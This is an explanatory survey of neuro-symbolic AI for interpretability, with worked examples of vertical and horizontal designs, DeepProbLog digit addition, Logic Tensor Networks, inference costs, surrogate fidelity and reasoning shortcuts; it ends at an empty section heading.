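# Neuro-symbolic architectures for interpretable AI: vertical designs, horizontal designs and the extraction of explicit knowledge from trained networks

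## Neural networks, symbolic systems and two ways of joining them

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives useful outputs. A symbolic system takes written statements, such as rules, logical formulas or computer code, and derives new statements from them by fixed steps. Researchers have built hybrids of the two since the early 1990s, and the field now has its own journal and conference. Scientific American describes the chess program Stockfish, a well-known hybrid, as combining a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

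Symbolic systems and neural networks have complementary strengths. The workings of a symbolic system are clear, but handling messy material such as human language takes vast sets of rules that are hard to build and slow to search. A neural network learns to handle such material from examples, but it stores what it learns in its weights. Bader and Hitzler's 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, points out that nobody can get at this knowledge directly to analyse, reuse or improve it. Much of the interest in hybrids comes from the hope of combining a network's ability to learn with a symbolic system's clarity. How far a hybrid does so depends on how its designers join the two parts.

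### One task, solved twice

Suppose a car has to decide whether to brake, given three yes-or-no facts: P (a pedestrian is close ahead), M (the car is moving) and F (a fence stands between them). Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single trained unit might settle the matter with this sum:

brake when 1.7·P + 2.4·M − 3.1·F > 3.2

A programmer might write this instead:

brake if and only if P and M and not F

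The two agree on all eight combinations of facts. With a pedestrian, a moving car and no fence, the sum is 4.1, which is over the threshold. Adding a fence lowers the sum to 1.0. A moving car with nobody ahead scores 2.4, and a pedestrian in front of a parked car scores 1.7.

The weights hold *implicit knowledge*, which lets the trained network perform its task but is not stated in a form a person could read. The rule is *explicit knowledge*, a term that also covers logical formulas, decision trees, automata (machines that step between a finite number of states), equations, fact bases and programs, all of which people can read, query and edit. A reader could recover the rule from three weights by hand, but this would be much harder for a real driving network, which may have millions of weights and takes pixels as input.

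Weights are good for learning because they can be adjusted in small steps. Training can raise a weight from 1.7 to 1.8 after one bad example and repeat such steps over a huge number of camera images, without anyone having to define what a pedestrian looks like. A rule can't be adjusted gradually, since it either contains "not F" or it doesn't. Researchers who want to train rules by the same method usually attach numbers to them first.

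The rule is easier to change, check and reason from than the weights are. If engineers decide that fences are too flimsy to count, they delete "and not F". To make the same change in the weights, they would have to retrain the network or redo the arithmetic, and then check that nothing else had changed. They can also prove without a test drive that the car never brakes while standing still, because the rule requires M. And they can reason backwards. If the car was moving, a pedestrian was close and the car did not brake, there must have been a fence. An ordinary feedforward network computes in one direction only. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural-Symbolic Computing* that this holds even when designers build the network directly from rules. It can infer the "then" part from the "if" part, but inferring the reverse requires a different kind of network.

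Rules with variables apply more widely still. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) gives the example of a network that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. The general rule is that X exceeds Z whenever X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z. It supports correct reasoning about any number of towers of any height, and it also applies to comparing handwritten digits. The rule's correctness does not guarantee that the network follows it, so the network's agreement with the rule has to be measured.

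### Vertical designs

In a *vertical design*, a neural network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner works on them. In the car, a network would take the camera image and output P and F, likely as probabilities, and the reasoner would apply the rule to them. P and F are then *concepts*, which are named intermediate variables that the network predicts and the reasoner uses.

According to *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, Sun and Bookman's collection from the 1990s already included this arrangement of separate but connected neural and symbolic modules among its categories. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues later called it "vertical hybrid learning" and based it partly on neuroscience, since some areas of the brain process visual input and others handle logical thinking. They propose placing a logic network on top of a deep network.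 The logic network would learn how the deep network's abstractions relate to one another and help the system explain itself.

They give two examples. In one, an object detector called Fast R-CNN draws boxes around parts of objects in a photograph. A Logic Tensor Network, which gives logical formulas degrees of truth between 0 and 1, then reasons about which parts belong to which kinds of object. The detector stays fixed and only the upper level learns. In the other, DeepProbLog, both levels learn together. The network's outputs enter a probabilistic logic program as *neural predicates*, which are logical predicates whose probability or degree of truth comes from a neural network.

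### Two meanings of "horizontal"

The meaning of "horizontal" is less settled. An earlier survey, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold et al., 2017), uses the word in describing how networks connect to other networks. An ensemble of networks lies in a horizontal plane, and fibring, a technique that combines the knowledge in one network with that in another, connects ensembles vertically.

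Two years later d'Avila Garcez and colleagues used "horizontal hybrid learning" in a different sense, to mean combining logical rules with data while a network trains. They wanted to address a shortage of data. A complex network trained on few examples tends to overfit, which means that it fits the quirks of those examples and does badly on new ones. An expert's rules can make up for some of the missing data, and the data can in turn refine the rules. The term also covers transfer, in which researchers extract symbolic knowledge from a network in one domain and use it to train a network in another, or extract it from a "teacher" network and add it to the training objective of a "student" network in the same domain. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (Gibaut, Grassiotto and colleagues, 2023) keeps this pair of terms. Lappin (2025) makes nearly the same distinction without using the terms,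 separating hybrids that inject constraints into a network or its training data from hybrids in which a network and a rule system stay autonomous and communicate through an interface.

Anton Kolonin used "horizontal neuro-symbolic integration" in a different sense, for a system that holds the same knowledge in two forms and can translate between them. The idea appears in a chapter of Goertzel, Iklé and Potapov (2022), *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2021 conference. Kolonin's example is knowledge about horses, which can be stored as a graph whose labelled nodes for properties and their values are joined by weighted links, or as the parameters of a deep network, which form a weighted graph without labels. Kolonin expects the labelled graph to be quick to learn but slow to act on, and the network to be slow to train but quick to act. A system with both could therefore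 learn a fact in symbolic form and move it into the network for speed, or translate what the network has learned into symbols so that people can check it. Kolonin contrasts this design with "vertical" systems, whose networks and knowledge graphs sit at different levels, and tries out both kinds of representation on a simple ball-and-racket game.

Both senses of "horizontal" involve knowledge moving between rules and weights. KBANN, a 1994 system that turns rules into a network, trains the network on data and then extracts revised rules from it, is horizontal in either sense. The two senses differ in what is left at the end. For d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, the term describes a way of training, which may produce only a network. The rules have shaped the weights, but training may also have overridden the rules, and nobody has to keep a readable copy of them. For Kolonin, it describes a finished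 system in which both forms exist and people can translate between them. This difference matters for interpretability because a network trained with the help of rules can be as hard to read as any other.

From here on, *horizontal design* means a hybrid in which a network and a symbolic system represent the same knowledge side by side, with translation in one or both directions. This is close to Kolonin's use of the term. Training a network with rules counts as horizontal design if the rules remain available as an account of what the network does.

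### Other maps of the field

The best-known classification of neuro-symbolic hybrids comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented six types in a 2020 lecture. Only some of them match the vertical or horizontal design.

| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go into a network and symbols come out, as in a language model | Neither |
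| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as AlphaGo's tree search does to judge Go positions | Close to vertical |
| 3 | A network interprets raw data as symbols and a symbolic system reasons about them | Vertical |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge supplies training data or a penalty during training | Horizontal only in the 2019 sense |
| 5 | Rules determine part of the network's structure | Horizontal if the rules still describe the trained network |
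| 6 | Symbolic reasoning takes place inside a network | Neither |

None of the six starts with a trained network and ends with a readable description. *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, by Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, presents a more formal scheme with the same gap. One of its three patterns of integration is "compilation", the one-off translation of one side into a form that the other can use, but all the variants it defines translate logic into the network. An older scheme, published by McGarry and colleagues in 1999, allows for extraction under the name "transformational" hybrids. Schmid recently updated this older scheme in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, separating methods that translate one way, such as the tree-extraction program TREPAN, from methods that translate both ways, such as KBANN. Schmid regards the two-way methods as somewhat niche.

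"Vertical" and "horizontal" describe a particular assembled system better than they describe a piece of software. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues classify Logic Tensor Networks as vertical, Schmid classifies them as two-way translation, and Fenske and colleagues use them to illustrate compilation. All three descriptions are correct because a Logic Tensor Network is a formalism that engineers can use in different ways. They can put one on top of an object detector, or use one to penalise a network during training for breaking a rule.

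There is also disagreement about what makes a system neuro-symbolic at all. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, give a formal definition based on inference. When the number of possible situations is finite, it amounts to a sum:

F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), taken over all interpretations ω

Here φ is a logical formula, and an interpretation ω is a complete assignment of values to the symbols. In the simplest case, the logic function l is 1 if the formula is true under ω and 0 if it is false. The belief function b, which usually comes from a neural network, gives the weight of ω. Consider the formula "P and M and not F" in a case where the car is certainly moving and the network gives probability 0.9 to a pedestrian and, independently, 0.2 to a fence. Only one of the eight interpretations makes the formula true, and its weight is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8, so F(φ), the probability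 that the car ought to brake, is 0.72. De Smet and De Raedt list 26 existing systems whose inference fits the definition.

This is a natural description of a vertical design, in which the interpretations connect the network to the logic. It deliberately leaves learning unspecified and does not involve translation between the two forms. d'Avila Garcez instead defines neuro-symbolic AI entirely by translation, as the application of the neurosymbolic cycle, in which people extract knowledge from a network, reason about it or correct it, and train it back in. Under that definition, a language model does not qualify merely because its inputs and outputs are words, though it would count under Kautz's first type.

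### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

A hybrid system is not necessarily interpretable. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) sorts hybrids by whether their intermediate representations and their decisions are explicit, and places 74 studies in the group where both are mostly implicit. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues cite work in which encoding rules into a network made it more accurate or quicker to train, but these gains do not depend on whether people can interpret the resulting network.

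A model is interpretable *by construction* when it makes decisions by applying explicit knowledge, as when the car brakes by following the braking rule. It is *explained afterwards* when a network makes the decisions and someone produces a separate account of them. That account can misdescribe how the network decides, a risk that doesn't arise with the braking rule because the car follows the rule directly. A vertical design usually mixes the two, so an engineer can see that the car braked because P was true, but not why the network output P.

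*Knowledge extraction* means producing an explicit description of what a trained network computes. Magnini (2026) treats it as the counterpart of knowledge injection, which puts symbolic knowledge into a network. Extraction often yields a *surrogate*, an explicit model built to imitate the network. A common way to build one is to use the network as an oracle, recording its outputs for many inputs and fitting a decision tree to the input-output pairs. d'Avila Garcez considers extraction the main bottleneck in scaling the neuro-symbolic approach, and possibly infeasible for a large language model taken as a whole.

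The standard measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. For a network f, a surrogate g and a distribution D from which the inputs x come,

fidelity = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from D

In practice, one draws n inputs from D, counts the matches and divides by n. The choice of D can change the result a good deal, so a fidelity figure means little without its distribution. Suppose the surrogate for the braking unit is "brake if P and M", which leaves out the fence. If all eight input combinations are equally likely, it matches the unit on seven, for a fidelity of 87.5%. On a route with no fences, it scores 100%. On a route where the car is passing a pedestrian behind a fence 30% of the time, it scores 70%.

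Fidelity is one of four criteria that d'Avila Garcez and colleagues take from early work on rule extraction. The others are accuracy, consistency (whether repeated training runs lead to rules that classify new cases alike) and comprehensibility, which researchers often measure by the number and length of the rules. Accuracy, the easiest to confuse with fidelity, is how closely the surrogate's answers match the right ones, whereas fidelity is how closely they match the network's. If a network brakes for shadows, a surrogate with perfect fidelity does too, and an engineer looking for the fault would want the surrogate to reproduce it.

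## Vertical designs: a network that perceives and a logic that reasons

DeepProbLog is the best-known vertical system, and its best-known task is adding two handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built it by adding neural predicates to ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In this task, the system receives two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and must give the sum of the digits. The task is small enough to follow from the pixels to the answer, and researchers still use larger versions of it to compare systems.

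### From two images to a sum

The program for the task has one rule:

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.`

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is the total of the two. To evaluate the neural predicate `digit`, DeepProbLog runs an image through a network of about 44,000 weights, which outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. The programmer supplies the definition of addition, so the network only has to learn to recognize digits.

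Suppose the network gives image one a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. It gives image two 0.9 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 1. The sum is 3 if the images show 1 and 2, or if they show 2 and 1:

P(sum is 3) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The same method gives 0.08 for a sum of 2 and 0.18 for a sum of 4, so the system's best answer is 3. The proof trace lists the two ways of reaching 3, with probabilities 0.72 and 0.02. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 treats the two readings as independent. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that assuming independence is a modelling choice, and that other neuro-symbolic systems represent dependencies between symbols.

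DeepProbLog finds the relevant combinations in four steps, which it takes over from ProbLog:

1. It replaces the variables in the rules with the particular values that matter to the question, and runs the network wherever it meets a neural predicate.
2. It rewrites the result as a single logical formula without variables.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes.
4. It feeds the probabilities in at the bottom of the circuit, multiplying them at each "and" node and adding them at each "or" node.

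The compilation step prevents double counting. In an example that Manhaeve and colleagues use, either a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.3, but this double-counts the case where both happen. The compiled circuit splits the possibilities into cases that can't overlap, such as "burglary" and "earthquake but no burglary". The probability of an alarm is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

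### Learning digits from sums

Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with the sum of their digits. If the correct sum for the pair above is 3, training should push the 0.74 towards 1, and the system has to calculate how each of the network's outputs should change.

It does this with derivatives, which measure how much the 0.74 would rise for a small rise in each output. The derivative for "image one shows 1" is 0.9, because that is the probability that image two shows the 2 needed to complete the sum. It is 0.1 for "image one shows 2" and zero for "image one shows 5", since no digit added to 5 makes 3. DeepProbLog computes these derivatives inside the circuit, where each node stores them along with its probability, and passes them to the network. Backpropagation, the usual training method for neural networks, then uses them to adjust the weights, without the logic needing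 access to the weights or the network to the rules.

The logic can also be seen as converting a label for the sum into approximate labels for the digits. Once the sum is known to be 3, image one shows a 1 with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) proved in *EM-NeSy* that the gradient (the full set of derivatives used in training) is the same as if someone had labelled the image "97% a 1, 3% a 2".

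An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so the labels are vague at first. A sum of 3 makes 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely and rules out the other six digits. A sum of 0 or 18 determines both digits. The same network classifies every image, so clues from different pairs accumulate. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports a network that, after training on sums alone, classified about 97% of digits correctly and got about 94% of sums of two single digits right.

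Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that sorted each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and reached higher accuracy. After a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers, although it had trained only on single digits. Its accuracy fell somewhat because there were more digits to misread, but the ordinary network could not handle longer numbers. These gains come from giving the system the definition of addition, not from its readable proof traces.

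### Degrees of truth instead of probabilities

As Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, explain, DeepProbLog treats a network's outputs as probabilities, while a Logic Tensor Network treats them as degrees of truth. It therefore needs functions that compute the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts. Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017), in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, used those of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B:

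| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | min(1, a + b) |
| A implies B | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

If "this is a cat" is true to degree 0.9 and "this has a tail" to degree 0.6, then "if this is a cat, it has a tail" is true to degree 0.7. An implication is fully true whenever its "then" part is at least as true as its "if" part.

For the two digits, the function for "and" gives 0.7 for "1 and 2" and 0 for "2 and 1", so "the sum is 3" is true to degree 0.7. This is close to 0.74, but the two approaches can differ much more. De Smet and De Raedt take the rule "happiness requires a coffee or a publication" and set happiness to 1 and the other two to 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic the rule is completely true, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the same numbers are independent probabilities, the rule has a 25% chance of being false.

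The choice also affects learning. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1, the Łukasiewicz "and" is 0 and stays at 0 if either input rises slightly, so the network gets no signal from that combination. In the probabilistic version, the same combination still gives a small signal. But fuzzy formulas take little computation to evaluate, since the truth of a compound statement follows directly from the truth of its parts, without a sum over possible situations.

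Donadello and colleagues applied the method to photographs, using the pairing with Fast R-CNN described in the previous section. The logic layer received only the detector's scores for each type of object and the coordinates of each box. From these it had to classify the contents of each box and identify which boxes showed parts of which others. The dataset had 10,103 images, labelled with 20 kinds of whole object and 39 kinds of part. They trained one version on the labelled examples alone and another on the examples plus axioms, such as "if x is part of y, then y is not part of x" and a list of the parts a cat can have. They scored "for all" statements by a kind of average, so that one tailless cat would not make "every cat has a tail" completely false.

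They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. For indoor objects, the version with axioms scored 0.800 at naming objects, against 0.756 for the detector alone. At finding parts it scored 0.598, against 0.172 for a weak baseline, a hand-written heuristic that mainly checked how far one box lay inside another. For animals and vehicles, the detector was better at naming objects, by 0.05 and 0.037 respectively. The axioms helped most clearly when the researchers corrupted 10% to 40% of the training labels. Both versions got worse, but the one with axioms declined less.

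This system has a vertical layout but does not produce a proof trace like DeepProbLog's. In the logic layer, each predicate, such as "cat" or "part of", is a small trained network that outputs a degree of truth. The axioms influence the networks' weights during training. When the system classifies a box, it computes the degree of truth for "cat" and compares it with a threshold, without applying any axiom. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call it an open question whether such designs compromise interpretability, since networks still govern their inference.

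### Frozen and jointly trained perception

Donadello and colleagues kept their detector fixed, while Manhaeve and colleagues trained their digit classifier through the logic. The difference affects where the concepts get their meaning.

A frozen detector has already learned its concepts from labelled examples. Engineers can test it on its own and change the rules without altering its outputs. But someone has to label the concepts, and the rules cannot improve the detector. If the detector gives a chair and a sofa identical scores, the logic layer can tell them apart only by the shapes and positions of their bounding boxes.

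Joint training needs no labels for concepts. It improves perception wherever the logic constrains what an input can be, as when a known sum raises the target for "image one shows 1" from 0.8 to 0.97. It can also learn numerical parameters in the logic program. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a system on a game of chance involving a coin and two urns of coloured balls, labelling each round only as a win or a loss. From 256 rounds, the system learned to tell heads from tails, identify the colours, and estimate the bias of the coin and the mix of balls in each urn. It then predicted all 64 test rounds correctly.

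In that game the network learned the intended concepts, but joint training does not guarantee this. Only the final answers constrain the concepts, and a network can get those answers right using concepts that mean something else, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Designers can reduce the risk by first training the classifier on some labelled concepts, or by supervising the concepts throughout, as in concept bottleneck models. Both methods need concept labels, so they reduce the labelling that joint training saves.

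Joint training also requires far more computation, because the system has to reason about every training example, usually many times over. A system with frozen perception can leave the reasoning until someone asks a question.

### Why exact inference becomes expensive

To add two numbers of N digits each, the system has to interpret 2N images, which have 10^(2N) possible readings. That is 100 readings for single-digit numbers, 100 million for four-digit numbers and 10^16 for eight-digit numbers. Checking one reading takes only one addition. As Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) explain in *DPNL*, the difficulty lies in adding up the probabilities of all the readings that give the right answer.

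Compiling a circuit avoids listing the readings one by one, and the system can then evaluate the circuit in time proportional to its size. But the circuit can grow exponentially. In general, exact probabilistic inference is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

DPNL is designed to avoid building the whole circuit. It fixes the digits one at a time and, for each partial reading, checks whether every completion gives the target sum, none does, or it is too early to tell. If the target is 63 and the first of two two-digit numbers starts with a 9, no completion can work, so a test that detects this lets the search discard all 1,000 combinations of the other three digits at once.

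The search can also stop early and still give limits on the true probability. In the two-digit example, suppose it has examined only the readings that begin with a 1. Those that sum to 3 have a total probability of 0.72, and the others have 0.08. The remaining 0.2 is unexamined, so the probability that the sum is 3 must lie between 0.72 and 0.92. Examining one more reading, "2 and 2", lowers the upper limit to 0.74 because that reading sums to 4.

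Valentin and colleagues compared this method with DeepProbLog and several others, including Scallop, which can save time by keeping only the most probable proofs, and A-NeSI, which trains additional networks to approximate the inference. The table shows the accuracy for sums of two N-digit numbers and the seconds of reasoning per training example for some of the systems.

| System | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
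|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timed out |
| DPNL (stopped early) | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| Scallop (most probable proofs) | 82.6%, 0.02 s | 75.2%, 0.95 s | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI ("explain" version) | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

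Stopping early barely reduces DPNL's accuracy on numbers of up to four digits. At eight digits, its results had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. The figures for A-NeSI reflect a short training schedule, and its developers reported 92.6% for four-digit numbers after longer training. A-NeSI was by far the fastest system at eight digits.

A more practical test in the same study uses a network to classify the margin, shape and texture of a leaf, and a fixed decision tree to determine the species from those features. DPNL identified 80.8% of leaves correctly after about 10 minutes, while DeepProbLog took about an hour and reached 43.3%. Both systems use exact inference, so they should compute the same probabilities from the same network outputs. The gap in accuracy therefore probably comes from differences in training or implementation, and only the difference in speed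 is evidence about the inference methods.

### Exploiting the structure of a problem

Addition is easier than the number of possible readings suggests. People add long numbers column by column, and only the carry passes from one column to the next. Seibt and colleagues used this structure with belief propagation, a method that passes probabilities between neighbouring parts of a problem and gives exact results for addition.

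With it, training a system to add two 15-digit numbers took about 2 minutes, and training one to add two 100-digit numbers took 8.5 minutes. Sending gradients back through the same inference took 8 and 36 minutes. The method is faster because the logic computes approximate labels for the digits and only the network has to be differentiated, which also lets it use reasoning software that has no derivatives.

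Accuracy was 75% for 15-digit numbers and 9% for 100-digit numbers. Most of the error comes from perception, so improving the logic would not raise accuracy much. *NeSyCat Torch* gives a simple benchmark: a classifier that gets 99% of digits right has a 0.99^(2N) chance of reading two N-digit numbers correctly. This is 74% for two 15-digit numbers and 13% for two 100-digit numbers.

Belief propagation is no longer exact when constraints form loops, as they do in Sudoku, where every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box. When Seibt and colleagues trained a system to judge whether 9 × 9 grids of handwritten digits were valid, belief propagation failed. A version based on random sampling reached 53%, barely better than guessing. DPNL, starting from a pretrained digit classifier and stopped early, reached 76% on the same kind of task.

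### Guaranteed constraints and faster hardware

Some applications need an output that obeys the rules more than they need an exact probability. A system that recommends drug combinations, for example, must never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. Training a network with a penalty for breaking the rules is not enough, because the network may still break them afterwards, as Belle and Marcus note.

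*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) adds a final layer that changes the network's output just enough to satisfy the constraints. In the paper's example, a network scores yellow at 0.3 and two other colours at 0.5 and 0.2, but the rules require yellow. The layer raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the 0.5 to 0.395 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged, so yellow narrowly has the highest score. If there are several variables, the layer handles them in a fixed order. Before the system runs, a compilation step works out which choices for the earlier variables would leave the later ones without a permitted value.

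The researchers tested the layer on finding routes across maps from the video game Warcraft. On grids of 30 × 30 squares, the exact methods timed out, and the approximate ones produced a valid path less than 7% of the time. CASPER's paths were always valid. It also handled sums of more than a thousand digits. CASPER guarantees that its outputs are valid but not that they are correct, so an unbroken path may not be the shortest. In a test on Sudoku puzzles, it solved 66% of boards correctly, against 25% for the best competitor that could handle the task.

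Hardware is a further obstacle. The graphics processors that run most neural networks are built for multiplying large matrices, but symbolic steps often consist of many small operations on data scattered through memory. In *CogSys*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured a system that solves visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its symbolic part performed 19% of the arithmetic but took 87% of the running time, and it could not start until the network had finished. The researchers designed a chip for this type of system and estimated that a puzzle would take 0.3 seconds on it, whereas existing hardware could take more than three minutes. The chip suits systems that represent symbols as long vectors, which DeepProbLog does not. For systems that use compiled circuits, a program called KLay rearranges the circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate them in parallel. Marra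 and colleagues caution that such acceleration does not stop the number of cases from growing.

Some of these remedies affect interpretability as well as speed. If A-NeSI answers with its prediction network, the answer comes from an approximation of the logic, and someone has to measure how often the network and the logic agree. A search that keeps only the most probable proofs still gives a trace of the reasoning, but an incomplete one. DPNL's early stopping has the advantage that the amount of probability left unexamined is known.

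### What the trace explains

A proof trace explains how the system got from concepts to answer. Marra and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful to the symbolic computation, since they record the steps the system took. This makes errors easier to locate. If image one is in fact a 7, the trace shows that the mistake is in "image one shows 1", not in the addition. A user can correct that concept and run the logic again, which gives a sum of 9 with probability 0.9.

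Even this part of the explanation can become too long to read. There are 10,000 ways for two numbers of up to four digits to add up to 9,999, and a complete trace would list them all. Marra and colleagues therefore call these systems interpretable by design only if the reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the logic.

As with the braking car, the step from pixels to concepts remains opaque. The trace contains the number 0.8 for "image one shows 1", but it doesn't show which strokes led the network to that number or why it left 0.2 for a 2. To find out, researchers have to study the network in other ways, such as looking for the groups of units that produce the output. Similarly, when a language model translates a question into logic for a solver, a reader can inspect the solver's steps but not how the model arrived at the translation.

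The gap also limits what engineers can prove. They can prove from the braking rule in the previous section that the car never brakes when the symbol M, which stands for "the car is moving", is false. But if a network supplies M and gets it wrong, the car can brake while standing still without breaking the rule. When the concepts are digits, a person can check them by glancing at the images. In a car, most of the problem is recognition, such as detecting a pedestrian in the rain, and the trace doesn't explain that part. It explains only a rule with three conditions.

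## When learned symbols do not mean what their labels say

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system reaches correct answers using concepts it has learned wrongly. Such shortcuts undermine the proof traces that make vertical designs attractive. Belle and Marcus, who argue for hybrid systems, acknowledge that networks may learn properties other than the intended ones and call this a present concern.

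### Three readings that fit four sums

A smaller version of the digit-addition task shows how this happens. The only digits are 0 to 4, and every training pair comes from one of four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a restricted task of this kind. As before, one network classifies each image separately, and the training labels give only the sums.

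The first sum forces the network to read images of 0 as 0, because no other pair of digits adds up to 0. The second then fixes the reading of 1. For the other three digits, let a, b and c be the values that the network assigns to images of 2, 3 and 4. Training requires only that a + b = 5 and a + c = 6. If a is 0, b would have to be 5, and if a is 1, c would have to be 5, which is out of range in both cases. The other three values of a all work:

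| Images of 2, 3 and 4 read as | Pair "2, 3" | Pair "2, 4" | Pair "3, 4" (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

All three readings fit the training data perfectly, so the training objective does not favour the first. More images of the same four sums would not help to distinguish them, and all three would score perfectly on a test set drawn from those sums.

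Suppose training arrives at the third reading and a user submits images of a 2 and a 3. The trace shows that the system read the first image as 4 and the second as 1, then added them to get 5. The derivation is valid and its conclusion is true, but both of its premises are false. The network may also give those premises a probability close to 1, in which case its confidence doesn't reveal the error. The system gives wrong answers only on new combinations, such as a 3 and a 4, for which it returns 3.

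A programmer could rename the symbol "shows 2" to "q17" throughout without changing any calculation. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how symbols get their meaning other than from the people who interpret them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026), treats reasoning shortcuts as failures of grounding. Training links the symbols to images, but only as closely as the rules and the data require.

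### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, let α be an assignment that turns them into the concepts the network outputs, and let β be the rules that turn concepts into an answer. An assignment fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training

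One of the assignments that fit is the intended one and the rest are shortcuts, so the restricted sums have two shortcuts. This count assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that those concepts determine the answer.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a simpler formula for a network that can learn any assignment and whose training data include every combination of concepts. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the n and still answer correctly, so there are nⁿ possible mappings for that answer. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers.

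If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, three of the four combinations call for stopping, so 3³ = 27 assignments fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. Under the earlier braking rule, "P and M and not F", seven of the eight combinations mean "don't brake". If one unrestricted network supplied all three facts, 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments would fit. By this formula, a task has no shortcuts only if each answer has a single possible cause.

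In a probabilistic system such as DeepProbLog, blends of these assignments also fit the data perfectly. The overview reports that in such systems, under the same assumptions, a task with no countable shortcuts has no blended ones either.

The number of assignments soon becomes too large to list. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a tool, countrss, that expresses the fitting condition as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. Engineers can run it before training, though it assumes that the network processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the constraints leave only the intended reading.

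The fitting condition also shows that designers can change the rules, the combinations in the training data and the assignments the network can learn. A fourth option is to add requirements to the training objective.

A network's structure can strongly affect whether it learns shortcuts. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, and kept 30 near-optimal models of each kind. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks and 82.9% of the models with a *semantic loss*, a training penalty for outputs that break the rules. When the researchers made the network process each digit separately, the share of models with shortcuts fell to zero for all three kinds.

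The digit classifiers in the previous section could learn the real digits from sums because 0 + 0 fixes how the network classifies 0, and each sum of 0 and another digit then fixes that digit. The restricted sums lack most of those pairs. For some rules, even complete data are not enough to fix what the symbols mean. For example, if the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is always right.

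### Stopping for the wrong reason

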